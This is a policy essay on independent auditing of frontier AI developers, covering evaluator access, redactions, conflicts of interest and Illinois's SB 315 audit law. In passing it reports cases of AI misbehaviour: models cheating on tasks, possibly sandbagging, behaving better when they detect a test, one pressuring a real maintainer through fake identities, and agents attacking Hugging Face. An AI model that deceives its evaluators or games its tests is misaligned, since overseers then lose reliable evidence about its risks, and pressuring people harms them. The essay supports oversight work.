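The developer usually reads the draft before publication. Outsiders can easily misread an internal chart, and the people who made it can correct them, but the company can also argue for softer wording. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

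A developer may also correct its report in response to a review, which is a good outcome but can hide the original mistakes. METR has therefore published reviews of both the original and revised versions. After METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, Anthropic supplied a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed that too and included an appendix on the differences. It did the same for the February risk report, and recommended that readers use the original review because it covers what Anthropic first submitted.

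Redaction is a harder problem. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

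METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a silent deletion, because readers can tell which conclusions to trust less. But they can't tell from the table whether METR read the hidden evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

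Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This reason has some merit, since a report on dangerous acceleration would add to the danger if it taught other companies how to accelerate. But a company could use the same argument to withhold commercially embarrassing information, and outsiders can't tell which kind has been redacted. METR also noted that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

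Cotra (2026) set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which argued that readers will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to see enough of the evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing evidence also makes it easier to tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment does not meet this standard on its central question, though METR is not obviously at fault.

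### What testing can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task during an audit is capable of it, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task under those conditions. It might have succeeded with better software tools, more attempts or clearer instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

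A model might also do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this. An AI system read the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote before its answers, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back strategically. The same search found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions whose answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Such questions matter because written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing. Reading it would reveal little if, for example, a developer had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and an outsider can rarely find out about such training without asking the developer.

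The audit depends on those answers being honest. In 2025 METR said that its practices for reviewing a developer's claims would not withstand a developer's attempts to game the review.

Models that recognize a test may behave better in it than they would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had and more often said that they were being tested.

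This could mean that the newer models are safer, better at spotting tests, or both. Suppose an older model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and a newer one in 10 of 100. In 60 of its runs, the newer model writes that this looks like a test, and it never attacks in those. In the other 40 runs it attacks 10 times, or 25 percent of the time. If those 40 runs are a fair guide to ordinary use, the attack rate fell from 40 percent to 25 percent, not to 10 percent. Even 25 percent may be too low an estimate, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

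Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't reliably solve this. When the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what it was told, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. Auditors can't tell which from the attack rate alone, and the two problems need different fixes.

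Cotra raises a related doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, which measure whether models behave as intended. It is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behavior or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that most company claims about this are too vague to verify. An auditor may have to do original research before they can audit that risk.

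Short deadlines make these problems worse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It ran a few tests, but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and on background knowledge of earlier models. METR called the result preliminary. Ten days may be enough to notice that a model is far more capable than the company says, but they leave little time to try several ways of drawing out a hidden ability or to investigate a strange result found near the end.

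Continuous monitoring would let auditors examine records of how staff and customers actually use a model, so they wouldn't have to finish before a launch or rely on staged scenarios that the model might recognize. But those records would show only how the model responded to requests people had actually made, so auditors would still need tests for rare and dangerous requests, such as one for help with a biological weapon.

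### When a finding expires

An assessment describes particular models at a particular time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. METR's review of the February risk report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so a more capable successor would need a new argument.

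The August risk report shows how quickly this becomes a problem. METR's review of the section on automated research covered the models as of July 15 and appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If METR is right that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in thirty-two. By the time readers learned that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, the company's staff could have been using considerably more capable ones.

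One remedy is to state in advance what a conclusion covers and when it lapses. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this argument to future models within a specified scope. This saves the auditor from starting again after every small update. But a scope based on test scores has the same weaknesses as the tests, so a model could stay within it while gaining a dangerous ability that no test measured.

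A fixed expiry date alone would be too crude for an audit finding, because the company might release a much stronger model the week after the audit. An auditor could combine a date with events. For instance, a finding might lapse after six months, or earlier if the developer gives staff a model that scores above a stated level, removes a safeguard the auditor relied on, or lets its agents work with less human review. The auditor would also have to say what happens when a finding lapses, since a lapse doesn't mean the model has become dangerous.

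The auditor also has to find out when one of these events occurs, and at first only the developer will know. Brundage and colleagues propose using automated monitoring to detect such changes at their higher assurance levels, but in January they judged those levels infeasible. Until such monitoring works, the auditor needs either a firm promise that the developer will report changes or people who stay inside the company between assessments, as METR's team has started to do at Anthropic.

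## Who conducts audits, and what keeps them independent

Most outside assessments of frontier developers come from a few small research organizations that specialize in testing AI models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, and large consulting firms began to enter the field in 2026. None of them appears to carry out the regular, company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Almost all of them get access to a developer only with its consent, so their independence depends a good deal on the terms of that access.

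### Specialist evaluators

METR, the nonprofit that measured the pace of research at Anthropic, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donations provide most of its funding. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from people who work at frontier developers, but the companies give it significant free use of their models. Its website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff.

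Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic. If each developer needed a team of that size, METR's technical staff could cover four companies, with almost nobody left for research. Money is also a limit. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) told potential donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. *Scheming research* describes Apollo's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with versions from before its release.

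Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, although OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting for the final version is too late. A model used inside the company can do harm long before its release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every running copy of the model. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The argument is strong, though Apollo was by then preparing to become an embedded evaluator and stood to gain if developers accepted it.

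Transluce is a nonprofit research lab under Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce kept a model's tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. This could be a problem for embedded assessors, because someone working on a developer's own machines may look like an employee to the model and so may see more careful behavior than a customer would.

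Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its methods might show that a model has recognized it is being tested, even if the model's output never mentions this.

None of these groups can compel a developer to hand over documents, and probably none of them could audit a whole company alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, a group that knows how to look for scheming would still need people who understand data centers, biological weapons and the effects of chatbots on their users. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill such gaps by subcontracting or forming consortia.

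### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at a frontier AI lab and has opportunities to do so. The institute tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also checked whether they could tell a test from real use.

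A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for fees or future contracts, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a government may want AI companies to invest in its country, or may use their models itself, and either could make it reluctant to embarrass those companies. New leadership can also change an institute's priorities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the US institute, CAISI, was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

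Tests of models also leave out much of what an auditor would want to know, such as whether managers followed the release procedure. In the United States, developers give CAISI early access to their models voluntarily, so CAISI, like the private groups, depends on their willingness to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and staff or move fast enough.

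The public and private assessors are also less separate than they look. The UK institute is one of METR's funders and partners. If both reach the same conclusion, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, though this is no reason to distrust either of them.

### Consulting, accounting and certification firms

The largest new entrant is Accenture, a consulting company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or about 40 times what METR sought for one of its lines of work.

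With that much money, Accenture could do a lot to relieve the shortage of assessors. But it also earns revenue by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If it found a serious fault in a model its clients already used, it would have to tell them that a product it had helped install was unsafe. Anthropic has written that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but a joint program of this size gives it a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

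Accounting firms have experience sampling records and documenting evidence, and could staff a large compliance audit quickly. But they would need to hire or borrow people who can tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full ability. Certification firms, whose experience is mostly with products built on AI models, lack similar expertise.

AVERI, by contrast, mainly promotes audits and proposes standards for them. Separating standard-setting from auditing is useful because an organization that sells audits has an interest in writing standards that its own staff can easily apply. AVERI would have the same interest if its planned pilots grew into a large auditing practice.

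### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies to verify the slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The two companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators. The worry is reasonable, but engineers may be less candid with an auditor when a colleague is watching.

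EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms that Anthropic announced in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans from November for each of its four assessors. The arrangements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Arrangement | Subject | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic decides which findings are sensitive enough to redact |
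| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring of models | The first assessment covers a single training run |
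| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week pilot from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers inside the company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has given METR's team company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models and their raw reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's tests, and many transcripts from past training and testing. It can ask for more,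 but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and thought OpenAI had plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord, but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion.

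### The right to publish

Anthropic has said that it can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions, but only within predefined categories of sensitive information, whereas for the acceleration assessment it could require redaction of any non-public information. The difference could be small in practice, since Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar requests. Both groups can tell readers when these restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

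The ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests catches nine out of ten deceptive answers from a released model, but only two out of ten from a more capable model that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce could publish only the result for the released model, even though OpenAI might already be using the internal model to do research. Transluce would give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could demand a better test.

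OpenAI's rule about conversations could also keep important facts out of Apollo's reports. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way, perhaps from server logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumor and misunderstanding, and a careful auditor would look for the logs anyway. But it lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish facts that exist only in employees' memories, such as what a manager said in a meeting before a release.

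OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that does little to help an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

Developers can also exert control by delaying publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, and the company can ask assessors to postpone publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. If the delay lasts several months, OpenAI could replace the model before the report appears.

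### When the developer pays

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees risks losing them by writing a harsh report. METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies, and Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Free computing can also create dependence, because an evaluator that came to rely on it would find its work much more expensive if the developer withdrew it.

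AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, forbids making an assessor's pay depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the assessor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which warns readers about a conflict without removing it. They also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

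In one such model, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would use it to hire the auditors. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $10 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the fund could cover one audit of each company and might have money left to train new auditors. The developers would still pay for the audits, but none could punish an auditor by withholding the next fee.

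Donations are a good temporary way to fund evaluators, and METR's record suggests that an evaluator can do serious work with them. They are less suitable for a legally required annual audit, because donors can lose interest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and it aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company knows the subject well, but it will be proposing rules for its own examiners.

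### When the developer chooses

Even an unpaid assessor may owe its position to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could interpret them broadly to keep out a well-informed critic.

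Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Without standard terms, a developer could turn down an auditor who insists on seeing complete training logs and publishing within 30 days, and hire one who asks for neither. If the terms guaranteed every auditor the logs and the right to publish, the developer would no longer have that option.

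Standard terms don't address differences in judgment. Two auditors with the same access may interpret the same ambiguous result differently, and the developer will soon learn which is more lenient. To keep the developer from hiring that one, someone else would have to choose the auditor, perhaps at random from a list of qualified firms. Some US proposals would have the government license private assessors, which could exclude the worst firms but wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the rest.

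With so few qualified groups, a lottery might not change much now. Reuters reports that a restriction was under discussion that would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would leave even fewer groups to choose from. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it had to choose between them, it would find it harder to repeat its early 2026 pilot, in which four developers each gave it access to their most capable internal models. An auditor who has seen several companies is also more likely to notice when one is unusually careless. Strict confidentiality rules and separate teams for each client would protect trade secrets with fewer drawbacks, though developers would have to trust the auditor more.

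### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

AI safety is a small field, and many of the people qualified to audit a developer have friends there or might like to work there. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company may unconsciously soften a report. One who has just left the company may have to judge their own earlier work.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person who moves between a developer and an auditor can't work on audits involving the old or new employer. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. In AI, a year's wait could leave a group like METR short of the few people who understand a developer's training methods, whereas it would do little harm in an industry with thousands of auditors.

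Cooling-off periods also don't address friendships between auditors and developers' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also disclosed that it worked from a shared research center that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants, who would normally have a conflict if they had lived with someone they were auditing. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but it names no individuals, so readers can't tell whether the people assessing Anthropic have friends there. A rule barring people from auditing a company where they have friends would be a more direct remedy than disclosure.

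Auditors embedded at a developer may form new friendships with its staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy drinks with the staff on Friday and then find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points are probably right. Staff can explain what the documents leave out, so the remedy would be to keep that access but rotate the auditors, or have colleagues who never enter the building review their conclusions.

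Earlier collaboration can have a similar effect. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert human control. The two previously worked together to stress-test OpenAI's anti-scheming training. That work makes Apollo's staff unusually well qualified, but they may also find it uncomfortable to conclude that the methods they studied with OpenAI don't work.

Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps a developer debug its training shouldn't later audit the results. The reported offer also shows a gap in rules that apply only to individuals, because a developer could hire an auditor's entire staff by buying the firm.

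### When the developer can end the access

An unpaid assessor with no friends at a company still depends on that company for future access. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. This pressure may be stronger than payment for a group like METR, since its donors support it because it can learn what other outsiders can't.

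The agreements of autumn 2026 only partly protect the auditor's independence. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. It can also report OpenAI's refusals publicly, which makes refusing more embarrassing. But the pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details of the larger assessment they intend to begin in early 2027. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the larger assessment.

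A longer fixed term would help protect an auditor's independence, especially if the developer could dismiss the auditor only for stated reasons. A law that gives auditors a right of access would help more, because the developer would have to admit an auditor even if it disliked the last report. The law would also need to stop the developer from replacing a critical auditor with a gentler one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove.

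### Evidence from banking, accounting and pollution control

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison works well for daily presence, since someone who spends months in a building can notice that staff routinely ignore a written rule, which a visitor with a checklist might miss. It is much weaker on authority. The regulatory supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent have government backing, and a bank can't end their work because it dislikes their findings. METR's staff have only the powers Anthropic has agreed to give them.

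Financial auditing has rules about who may audit whom, and in the US, inspectors also examine the auditors' own work. AI assessors have no such inspectors, although Brundage and colleagues say their plan requires credible oversight of auditors. An inspector could review an assessor's files to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But if the assessor had read the key records on the developer's own machines, the files might contain little besides notes. The inspector would therefore need a right of access to the developer's systems, and the developer would have to preserve the records as they were at the time of the audit.

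Experiments can also show whether rules for auditors work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in 2013. A randomized trial assigns people to different rules by chance, so a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the rules.

Frontier AI has too few developers to copy that method directly. With six companies, three under each set of rules, one unusually careful company could determine the result. It is also harder to check whether an AI auditor was right. A second inspector can take another sample from a factory's chimney, but a second team testing a model may miss the same hidden ability as the first.

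A smaller experiment on the assessors themselves would be more practical. Researchers could write 40 realistic audit files, plant a serious flaw in 20 of them, and give all 40 to two randomly chosen groups of assessors. They would tell one group that the developer will choose next year's assessor, and the other that a lottery will. If assessors in the first group missed nine flaws on average and those in the second missed four, that would be good evidence that the developer's power to choose makes assessors more lenient. The same design could compare payment rules, but it would cover only flaws that researchers know how to plant.

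## State laws: the Illinois audit mandate and its counterparts

The agreements between developers and their evaluators last only as long as both sides want them to. But starting in January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits. A California bill from December 2026 would go further than the Illinois law by placing evaluators inside the companies.

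SB 315 had little opposition in the legislature. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records sponsors from both parties, a Senate vote of 52 to 5 on May 21, and a House vote of 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

### Who needs an auditor, and when

The mandate covers large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Since the $500 million threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, a startup that first passed it in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from April 1.

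In the Illinois General Assembly's final text, these dates are for hiring the auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could sign a contract in January 2028, receive the report in December and publish it in January 2029. An auditor who finished early in 2028 would have little to examine, because the Illinois duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit mandate. The first informative reports will therefore probably appear in late 2028 or 2029.

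### What the audit covers

Lawyers disagree about the scope of the audit. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations", which would include everything from incident reports to whistleblower protections. Under a narrower reading, the audit covers only the developer's framework.

The text doesn't support either reading. It calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10, and uses the same phrase again when it lists what the report must contain. The narrower reading may come from the heading of Section 10, "Frontier AI framework", but the section also contains several other duties. An auditor has to check whether the developer:

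- published and followed a framework on the ten required topics, reviewed it each year, and published a justification for any material change within 30 days
- published a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- sent the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework
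- published the previous year's audit report on time.

The duties to report critical safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. One argument for a wider scope comes from Section 17, which lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the Illinois law, but only if that rule requires outside audits of both their risk assessments and their incident reporting. Its drafters may have assumed that the Illinois audit also covered incident reporting. But the audit clause is stronger evidence for the narrower scope, especially since it uses "this Act" when it refers to the whole law.

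An auditor would see part of the incident process anyway, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in its framework that an on-call team will investigate every serious alert within a day, the auditor can check the team's records.

The rule against misleading statements may be the hardest to audit. An auditor would have to compare what the company tells the public with what its staff know. METR did something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The Illinois rule doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so an auditor might also have to judge what the company's managers believed.

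Section 10 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so this is a compliance audit. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their duties. An auditor could report that a safety officer signs every release form but has never managed to delay a release. Readers would learn something about how well the company is run, but not whether its safeguards work.

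### Choosing the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could meet this test by bringing in specialists. Nobody has to approve the auditor in advance, so the developer makes the first judgment about competence, and the attorney general could dispute that judgment only later.

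To keep auditors independent, the Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as shares or another investment. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so its effect on other business ties is less clear. The phrase can't cover every payment, since the Act allows audit fees. If Accenture ever wanted to be Anthropic's statutory auditor, a court might or might not apply the phrase to a joint program such as the one the two companies have.

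The Act doesn't address friendships or cooling-off periods, and it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one each year. It does require the report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit.

### What the auditor may see

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. No auditor of a frontier developer has previously had such a right under US law. But "materials" most naturally means documents and data. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run new tests on a model, both of which matter much at the higher assurance levels. An auditor could make a good argument that it can't assess whether senior staff have real authority without talking to them.

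The developer may also impose security measures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. Limiting copies of model weights or details of a weapons test is sensible, but a ban on notes would be much more damaging, because the auditor might be unable to show later why it reached a conclusion. The Act doesn't specify what should happen if a security measure prevents the auditor from doing the audit well. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so the auditor could at least disclose the problem there.

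### Who can read the report

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must also explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend any improvements, and name the people involved. The lead auditor signs it. "Substantially" and "material" leave a lot to the auditor's judgment. If a developer ran 19 of 20 promised tests, one auditor might treat the omission as trivial, while another might check whether the missing test covered biological weapons.

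The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted ground, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting the bare fact that it had skipped a test.

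The state sees no more of the audit report than the public does. The developer sends its redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. Another clause gives both offices access on request, but only to a version "with redactions". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let that state's attorney general see the full report, so Illinois's decision not to provide full access appears deliberate.

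Two other provisions show that lawmakers thought the state might sometimes obtain the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. The attorney general could presumably demand these documents during an investigation or lawsuit. But officials would first need grounds for suspicion, and the evidence for it might be in the redacted passages. Giving the state the full report in confidence would have been better, and the public-records exemption would already have protected it.

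### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to get an audit, fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the Act, but they keep any rights under other laws.

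A bad audit report may document a violation, though it is not itself one. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped three promised tests. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if a court treated these as one violation, and $7 million if it treated them as a first violation and two later ones. The larger penalty would be 1.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company the mandate covers and 0.035 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The bigger companies will probably worry more about how customers, insurers and opposing lawyers react to the report than about the penalty.

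The penalty clause doesn't specifically mention refusing to give an auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access doesn't satisfy the Act, but this is a less certain basis for a penalty than an explicit rule would be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Under either law, a large developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois requires the same disclosure in addition to the audit.

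| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside review of large developers | Who chooses the outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties begin in January 2027 | The developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with audits from January 2028 | A yearly compliance audit | The developer |
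| California's Assure Act | Proposed | Evaluators work inside the company | The state |

There is a case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that can guide later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. But officials need staff and information to use that power, and the paper concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation. Without routine audits, a false claim may come to light only through a whistleblower or an accident.

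### One framework for three states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they have become a national standard in practice, because developers offer their most advanced models nationwide. A developer would have little reason to write a different framework for each state. If it used one framework, the Illinois audit would test the same document that the developer uses to comply in California and New York.

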